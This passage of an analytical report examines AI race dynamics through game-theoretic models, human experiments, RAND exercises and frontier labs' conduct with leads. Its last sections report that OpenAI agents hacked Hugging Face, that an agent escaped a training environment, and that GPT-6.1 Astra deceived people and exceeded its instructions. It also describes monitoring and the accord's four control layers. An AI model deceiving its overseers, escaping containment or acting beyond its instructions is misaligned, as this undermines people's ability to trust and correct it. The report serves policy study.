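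A laboratory that slows down alone also achieves little. If one of the three adopted the common-rule pace, the other two would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring.

### When nobody can get ahead

Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory immediately published its findings about capability. All three would then work from one shared frontier. A laboratory that did more research would speed up its rivals as much as itself, so it could not improve its odds of winning the prize. It would also face the full danger of its research, since that research would advance the shared frontier. Each laboratory would therefore make the same trade-off between speed and danger as under a common rule, and all three would slow to the same pace without one.

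In formal models, developers race less when rivals are certain to catch up. If rivals catch up immediately, a lead is worth nothing, so nobody hurries to get one.

Real publication would fall short of this because, as Gan points out, laboratories would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. Any delay gives the publishing laboratory a head start, which restores part of the contest. With Gan's numbers, a one-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 1.08, and a seven-month head start, equal to China's average lag, multiplies them by 1.7. The model also leaves out the harm that criminals could do with published methods, because Gan counts only failures and loss of control as catastrophes.

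The result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' model, even though races between level teams are the most dangerous kind in that model. When *D* is 0, the winner takes no precautions. Each of their level teams can win by dropping a precaution, while laboratories that share everything cannot get ahead whatever they do. Racing depends less on how far apart the rivals are than on whether extra speed would give one of them a lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together and each can still pull ahead for a few months, so they have the strongest reason to hurry in either model.

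### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 75 percent and the 18 months are judgments that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their compute into research. The model therefore shows how large the effect of a prize would have to be to explain racing that fast, if the other inputs were right, but it cannot show that real laboratories are racing for a prize.

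Some conclusions depend on the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, and the contest accounts for an average of 44 percent of the gap instead of 65 percent. If it is below about 12 percent, the laboratories would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest, because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but Gan argues that the probability in this model should be higher than general estimates of AI risk because the model assumes a fast takeoff.

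If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, the laboratories do not choose a 50 percent share, whatever the strength of the contest. At Gan's baseline strength, they race as fast as they can.

The most important assumption is that safety research makes progress while the laboratories wait. If it did not, waiting would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous models, and the laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

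Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate of the risk from any laboratory. The numbers in the other race models are also scenarios. These models use assumed inputs, so their percentages are useful for comparing situations within a model, but not for predicting how likely a catastrophe is.

### Racing that neither side wants

In Gan's model, each laboratory sets its pace once, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyses two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises, rather than coming from a single prize. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A catastrophe can happen only while the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle.

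In the simplest version, the risk of catastrophe per unit of time is a constant, λ, whenever the leading firm is past that point. There are then three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps both at the pace of safety research.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

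With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would earn more by going slowly, but neither can make that happen alone. This range has width (1 − *g*)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts its rival. If β were close to zero, firms would race only when racing was good for both.

In the middle range, whether a leader slows down depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one worked example, with the values above and a risk equivalent to 0.9, one firm is slightly ahead. If it expects its rival to slow down once they are level, it lets the rival catch up. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races too, because racing would earn it 0.345 for each unit of its starting profit and slowing down would earn it 0.340, a difference of less than 2 percent. When safety research is too far behind, the leader races even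 if the follower would have cooperated, because waiting would take too long.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain. Suppose each firm sees its rival's models only after a delay of *L*. A firm that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the other can respond. If safety research advances at half the top speed (*g* = 1/2), a six-month delay gives the firm a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. When the risk is in the middle range and has an upper limit below the second cutoff, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. Whatever the delay, they cannot sustain restraint when the risk is below the first cutoff, and they can when it is above the second.

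*Cooperating against Catastrophe* recommends that firms let outsiders track their unreleased models. Firms can use a model privately while delaying its release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. The difference comes from timing. Armstrong's teams make a single choice, with no chance to respond later, so information only helps them decide when to gamble. Firms that meet repeatedly can each hold back as long as the other does, and they need information to check that it has. AI companies release models several times a year, so the repeated model fits them better, at least until one of them gets close to a breakthrough that would end the contest.

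### Two countries and the value of coming second

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the contest between the United States and China as one choice for each country, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents risks such as war, misuse and loss of control.

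A country that accelerates alone gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 50 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone then improves a country's expected payoff by 10 before the cost. If the cost is 6, both countries accelerate, their chances stay even, and each ends up 6 worse off than if neither had. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. If the cost is 15, neither country wants to accelerate first, so restraint is stable. But racing is stable too, because once one country accelerates, both pay the cost anyway and the other does better by keeping up. Restraint then depends on each country trusting the other not to accelerate.

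In this model, catch-up affects *B*. If the loser could soon do most of what the winner does, *B* might be 80 instead of 50. Accelerating alone would then gain only 4 before the cost, and a cost of 6 would be enough to make restraint stable. A government that wants less racing can therefore try to convince its rival that coming second is tolerable.

Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. If two created more, the second country would have some reason to hold back. They also leave out the possibility that coming second is better because the follower can learn from the leader's mistakes. The countries in their model start level, so it describes the incentive to gain a lead but not how a country behaves once it has one.

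In another version of the model, the countries choose again in each period until one of them reaches AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development is profitable in the meantime. As AGI seems closer, the prize matters more and those earlier profits matter less. An agreement might therefore be easiest to reach while people think AGI is far away, though fewer of them see a need for one then.

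*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, starts from a harsher game in which the countries can sabotage each other. They would grow fastest by cooperating, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it. The prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike both make this worse. Unlike Abraham and colleagues, Root finds that repeating the game adds to the rivalry. The two papers similarly conclude that the countries may have reason to cooperate if the risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation are large enough.

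Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also imply that it is too dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and countries care most about survival, then a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to go to war. In the notation of Abraham and colleagues, *c* would rise with *A* − *B*, so a bigger prize would not necessarily make racing more attractive. Whether it does depends on which rises faster, and on whether governments notice the risk of war as readily as the prize.

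### Pausing out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes both a leader and a follower. Each of two countries either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, so *W* is the winner's advantage. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent risk that people lose control of its AI. Both countries would then lose *C*, which can be greater than 1, so losing control can be much worse than losing the race.

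The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race (*W* = 1) with moderate uncertainty about who will win. It shows how bad each country must think losing control would be before it stops racing. If both countries do the same thing, the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning with a gap of 0.2 and an 88 percent chance with a gap of 0.4.

| Leader's advantage | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
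|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *C* below 0.76 | Never | 0.76 to 2.16 | Above 2.16 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 0.70 | 0.70 to 1.57 | Never | Above 1.57 |
| 0.4 | Never | *C* below 2.10 | Never | Above 2.10 |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. With a gap of 0.4, it would pause even if losing control did it no harm beyond forfeiting the victory. The follower becomes less willing to pause, because it will probably lose if both countries are careful, so taking a risk is its best chance of winning.

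Overall, the lead still makes the world safer in this model. If the gap is 0.2 and *C* is 1, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader's chance of winning falls from 73 to 56 percent, and the risk of losing control is about 7 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced. A government might find it harder to accept such an increase in its chance of defeat than the formula implies.

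The winner's advantage, *W*, matters more than the gap. If catch-up halved *W* to 0.5, with the gap at 0.2, both countries would pause whenever *C* was above 0.29, rather than only when it was above 1.57.

Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and that a mutual pause may be closer than people assume. Most of their evidence is open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. It shows that more people were worried, but not that the American or Chinese government feared losing control more than losing the race. The 15 percent risk is also an input to their model, taken from surveys of experts. In the model, the countries choose only once and the race ends when one of them wins, so a follower cannot catch up later and build an unsafe system.

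### A longer lead and a larger prize

A longer lead gives the leader more time for caution, but it is also a larger prize, which makes everyone hurry. Most of the models isolate one of these effects. Armstrong and colleagues vary the lead and keep the prize fixed. In Gan's model, the laboratories arrive at the same time, so none has a lead to use for caution, but each wants one. The probability of catastrophe in that model falls from 75 to 49 percent when the contest is made half as decisive, and rises to 81 percent when it is made twice as decisive.

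Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose on average if any of them reaches AGI. They also found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed.

We can combine the two effects by letting the prize *e* depend on the lead *D* in the formula *s* = *D*/*e*. A longer lead then makes the leader more careful only if the prize grows proportionally less than the lead. Suppose the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If the prize also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4. If the prize triples, from 0.3 to 0.9, the safety level falls from 0.67 to 0.44.

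That condition probably holds for limited uses of a lead. A company with early access to a model for finding software flaws fixes the worst ones first, so the tenth month is worth less than the first. The condition fails if a long enough lead turns into lasting dominance. Close to that point, another month could be worth more than all the earlier ones together, and both sides would rush.

In Sytsma's simulations of economic dominance, a much longer head start made extreme dominance only moderately more common. If those simulations are a fair guide, a longer lead would help the leader be careful. But governments act on what they believe a lead is worth, so a country convinced that six more months will bring permanent victory will behave as if that were true.

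The follower may respond differently from the leader. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, both countries pause when *C* is above 0.29 if the gap is 0.2 and the winner's advantage is 0.5. If the gap grows to 0.4 and the winner's advantage to 1, the leader still pauses, but the follower races unless *C* is above 2.10. A leader that wants both sides to be cautious therefore has to reduce what its rival stands to lose, for example by credibly promising to share the benefits.

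The models of Gan, Armstrong and Roussel and their colleagues leave out copying, except in Gan's case of complete sharing. Copying seems to account for much of the speed of real followers. It shortens the leader's lead, which leaves less time for safety, but it also reduces what anyone can gain by going faster. If copying accounts for most of China's speed, the catch-up formula given earlier implies that the United States has little to gain from racing China. In that case, the stronger pressure to hurry comes from the race among American companies.

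## Experiments and policy exercises with human players

The race models assume that each side works out its best choice and makes it. Experiments can test whether people behave this way. Few experiments on racing include a choice about safety, and the most relevant one dates from July 2026.

### Two companies, safe or unsafe

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African. Each person played a company racing against one other participant.

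In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earned more points than a Safe one, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent played Unsafe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

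The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. Losers faced no risk, and one player's setback did not hurt the other, whereas in most AI race models a disaster harms everyone.

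| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play Safe | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe moves in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting data, that players would be more careful at 90 percent risk than at 60. They were not, although with groups of this size the true difference could be about six percentage points in either direction. The drop from 64 to 56 percent was only just statistically significant. But the researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once the analysis accounted for nationality and players' earlier moves, the level of risk had no significant effect.

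Contrary to another prediction, players' attitudes to risk didn't matter either. Before the race, each player chose one of six coin-toss gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Players who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

The players' indifference to a higher risk conflicts with the theory. According to the researchers' analysis, the best strategy when the risk is 90 percent is to start Safe and then copy the opponent. If players strongly favoured whatever earned most, Unsafe moves would almost disappear. To match the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players hardly responded to differences in earnings. The players may not have calculated carefully for a prize of £2. A government deciding whether to race would have advisers to calculate the best strategy, but it would have to guess the risk, which the players saw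 on their screens.

### What leaders and followers did

The opponent's previous move mattered more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had played Unsafe in the previous round, which is enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. Some of this may reflect pairs who were reckless from the start. The researchers' planned analysis accounts for such differences between pairs. It found that after a player's own Safe move, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third, and the effect was not quite statistically significant.

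The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, enough to lower a 50 percent chance to 43 percent. This fits the models in which a leader can be cautious and a follower gambles. But the result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis included each player's opening move.

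After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and leaders were, if anything, more likely than followers to play Unsafe again. Winners also played Unsafe more often than losers over the whole race, largely because the rules started players level and let them get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than their opponent. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of being ahead from leaders' existing tendency to play Unsafe.

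That is a problem for the plan to get ahead and then slow down, because if a company gains its lead by cutting corners, the people running it may keep cutting them. Fernández Domingos and Han found the patterns involving position by exploring the data after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm these patterns.

### Experiments that assign the lead

Assigning leads at random is a better way to learn what they do. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) came close to this in a Montreal laboratory, where 94 people ran 470 races to accumulate 16 points of knowledge. Players started level, two points apart or four points apart, and those who started ahead in one race started behind in another. In each round they could invest nothing, one point at a low cost or two points at a much higher cost. If both invested, each gained an extra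 point from the other's research. The winner received a prize, and the loser still had to pay for their own research.

In the longer races, players invested most when level, averaging 1.65 points a round, compared with 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. About 95 percent of players who started ahead won. The order of investment matches the theory Kassab and Xie were testing, although the theory also predicts that a follower two points behind will give up completely and that the leader will then coast. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains why a follower might quit. Even a tiny head start can drive out a rival who has no chance of jumping ahead, but a follower who does have a chance will compete hard.

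Level players put in a high effort, which supports the view that close races are the most intense. Followers eased off in Montreal but seemed more inclined to gamble in the online experiment, probably because going faster had different consequences in each. In Montreal, a follower had to pay for extra research and would probably lose the money. Online, an Unsafe move immediately earned a follower more points and carried a risk only if the follower went on to win. An AI company that is behind may face both situations. It might be unable to afford more chips but still be able to skip a month of testing, so lower spending would not show that it has become more careful.

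*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) varied the value of a lead. In the part of the study with randomly assigned starting positions, 86 people in Zurich paid for a chance to advance one step against a rival. The leader earned 200 points a round and the follower nothing. Level players split the 200 points in one condition and earned nothing in the other, which raised the value of getting ahead from 100 points a round to 200. When being level earned nothing, level players invested 28 to 35 percent more. Followers invested less, because they no longer gained anything by drawing level.

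The level players' response agrees with Gan's model, in which laboratories go faster when the contest for first place is more decisive. The followers' response suggests that a country far behind might try less hard if it expected no gain from catching up. Neither laboratory study gave players a safety choice, so they measure how hard people race, not how many precautions they drop.

Earlier experiments produced conflicting results on the effects of a lead. Kassab and Xie describe a 2002 study by Zizzo in which leaders invested no more than followers. In a 2005 study by Silipo, players could cooperate on research. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started with one player ahead, but they stopped as they neared the finish. This late breakdown is consistent with Abraham and colleagues' prediction that an agreement on AGI will be easier to sustain while AGI still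 seems far away.

### Whether copying calms a race

In the formal models, there is no reason to race if rivals are certain to catch up. The Montreal results suggest that copying can instead encourage investment. Players invested more in the round after both had benefited from each other's research. The increase was largest for followers, at about one point on a scale that went up to two. However, players benefited only when both had invested, so some of the increase must come from people who were already investing heavily and continued to do so.

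If the effect is real, the timing of the copying matters. A follower that can copy during the race has a better chance of winning and so a reason to stay in it. If it knows that it will get the same capability soon after losing, it has less reason to hurry. Chinese developers can copy American models both during the race and after losing it, and no experiment has yet shown which incentive is stronger.

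### Officials and experts in a simulated crisis

The research organisation RAND has run less controlled exercises that put people with more relevant experience in a harder situation. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, players spend two hours discussing a crisis as senior American officials. A simulated national security adviser leads the meeting, staff present options, and the players recommend a course of action to the president. Girven, a member of the team, wrote in October 2025 that RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The sessions totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people a session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of sessions.

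*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

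Players disagreed about what China would gain by developing AGI first. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. How strongly players believed in this advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American developers but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

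The race models, including RAND's own, predict this. But Predd and colleagues did not assign beliefs to the players, so someone who already favoured a hard line on China might have adopted the view of AGI that justified it. Everyone also learned at the start of the scenario that China was attempting a sprint, which may have made a race seem normal.

The players knew they were guessing. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage, and to check China's timetable and the company's claim. Many still recommended measures that would speed up American AI whatever the answer, including public investment, looser energy regulation and access for AI companies to sensitive or even classified data. If real officials do the same, they may start racing before they know what a lead is worth.

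Intelligence Rising, an older strategy game, lets teams playing governments and AI companies compete over a longer simulated period. Its facilitators have published lessons from 43 games over four years. Teams often spied on each other and used cyberattacks, mostly to steal research. Cooperation was difficult, and governments spent much of their time dealing with the effects of the previous generation of AI. Games tended to end with several winners instead of one.

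The spying and the shared victories are both consistent with short leads. But the game's designers decided how easy it would be to steal technology, and the facilitators judged whether players' plans succeeded, then drew the lessons from memory. The games are more useful for finding moves that a simple model omits, such as theft, than for estimating how often real governments would make them.

Neither kind of exercise reproduces the institutions that would make the decision. RAND's players did not answer to voters or shareholders, could recommend a risky policy without facing the consequences, and had two hours to reach a view. A real government might be more careful because its mistakes would matter, or less careful because the companies, agencies and politicians that stood to gain from racing would lobby it.

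### An experiment on certain catch-up

None of these studies varied how likely the loser was to catch up, but the online game could do so with a small change. Suppose the winner earns 10 points a round for ten rounds after the race. In one condition, the loser never catches up and earns nothing. In the other, the loser always catches up after two rounds and earns 80 points. Winning is then worth 100 points more than losing in the first condition, but only 20 more in the second.

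The second condition would also pay players more in total, which might change their behaviour by itself. Giving both players an extra 40 points in the first condition would make the totals equal. The winner and loser would then get 140 and 40 points without catch-up, and 100 and 80 with it. A setback should wipe out both players' earnings, as a catastrophe would, so that 180 points are at risk either way. If people respond to the value of being first, they should choose fewer Unsafe moves when catch-up is certain.

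A third condition could test whether the certainty of catching up matters. The loser would have an 80 percent chance of catching up at once and earning 100 points, and a 20 percent chance of never catching up and earning nothing, so the average would still be 80 points. If players rushed more in this condition than when catching up was certain, then even a small chance of permanent defeat would be enough to make them rush more.

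The researchers should also give some players a random head start of one or three steps, which would show what a lead does to people who did not take risks to get it. In some races, the follower could copy part of each step the leader takes, to separate copying during the race from catching up afterwards. The study would have to be much larger than the July 2026 experiment. Judging by how much players varied in that experiment, it would need at least 400 people in each condition to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points in the share of Unsafe moves.

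RAND could run a simpler version with officials. Half of the groups, chosen at random, would read an intelligence assessment that China will match any American breakthrough within three months, and the other half would read that China will need three years. Facilitators would follow the same script for all groups. Raters who did not know which assessment a group had read would then score how aggressive its recommendations were.

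## What companies have done with time ahead of their rivals

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it spent six months before the launch on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. One reason was "acceleration risk", the danger that releasing a powerful model would make other developers hurry. OpenAI consulted expert forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 less than GPT-3 would reduce this risk.

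OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. With hindsight, it could have done so and still been first, because no rival clearly matched GPT-4 for about a year. Its partner Microsoft released the model to the public even before OpenAI did, by putting it into the Bing chatbot in February 2023. Within days the chatbot was insulting and threatening some users.

Google was cautious until a rival overtook it. It demonstrated a chatbot model called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because executives feared that false answers would damage the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that they planned to speed up safety reviews and accept more risk. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg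 later reported that some employees who tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it.

Google sped up within weeks of a competitor's launch, using much the same technology as before, which is good evidence that pressure shortens safety work. But ChatGPT also showed that people would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes, and Google might have decided for that reason alone that it had been too careful.

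By 2025 OpenAI had several close competitors. In April of that year, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had given some testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so a shorter period need not mean less testing, but they mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

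### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they will use if they find any. OpenAI announced a new version of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

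Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its February 2025 framework, saying that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready, with an exception if a rival went ahead without them. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker written commitment to use a lead to delay development, which applies only if Anthropic believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

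The argument for such clauses is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents little by withholding its own. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each badly controlled model adds to the danger no matter how many others exist.

OpenAI tightened its safety requirements in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company called its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack without human help.

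### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of a company using its lead. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model but withheld it from the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as capable. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, 2026). The developer Simon Willison thought the restriction necessary because other models would soon have the same abilities (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations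 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

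Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Far fewer of the flaws it found there had been fixed by 22 May.

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
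| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a full check, because the maintainers preferred to receive them directly. Maintainers had fixed 14 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic expected many more fixes, since it normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Its count also probably missed some repairs that nobody had announced. But Anthropic also described a shortage of people. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

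In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a "fantastic PR move", complained that almost nothing had been fixed, and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests that the model was better, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Schneier is right that outsiders could not check most of the results, because Anthropic withheld the details to protect users who had not yet installed the fixes.

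It is unclear how long the partners' advantage lasted. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public in June. On 7 August, four months after the launch of Glasswing, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might be able to attack well-protected systems by itself, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Another developer may have matched Mythos Preview earlier, so four months is closer to an upper limit on Anthropic's lead than an estimate. Chinese developers seem to have taken longer, since Kimi K3 failed to exploit the Chrome flaws in July.

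Four months was enough to fix the flaws at Mozilla and probably at other organisations with large security teams, but not in open-source software. Anthropic estimated that its scans had already found about 3,900 serious flaws, of which it had reported 530. Even if it made all those reports in the six and a half weeks after the launch, reporting the rest at that rate would have taken about another nine and a half months, and the last repairs could not have started until then. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model. A lead in finding flaws was therefore worth most to organisations that could already repair them, and paying open-source maintainers might have increased its value more than another month would have.

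Anthropic delayed the public release of Mythos Preview but continued its research. Its employees had been using the model since February, which may have helped them build the next one. The restriction cost Anthropic some sales, but it is weak evidence that a leading company would stop development for the sake of safety.

### OpenAI slows down

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and soon afterwards OpenAI found signs of hacking ability in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing one stage of training for two weeks on models it meant to release and putting its largest planned training run on hold. It also began to monitor its models much more closely, which used compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the compute being monitored.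 Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

The slowdown was brief for customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of confirming that the model was its first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Later in September, an agent escaped from a training environment, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. The company said this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

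On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model deceived people too often and went beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so shelving it meant giving up something valuable. But Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the decision may have delayed OpenAI's next major release by only a month or so. Also in November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

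OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action in the Senate just over a week before the August announcement, according to TechSpot. The company was also short of compute, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by delaying a new model. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan while Sam Altman was discussing a joint pause with rival laboratories (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

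Some evidence points away from greater caution at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI wrote to its oversight committees that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, add that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition for pacing the frontier. Pressure from staff may explain some of OpenAI's restraint, whatever its position in the race.

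### The White House Accord

The day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two-page accord commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

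1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

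The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties, that companies seem free to choose their own evaluators, and that they don't have to publish the findings.

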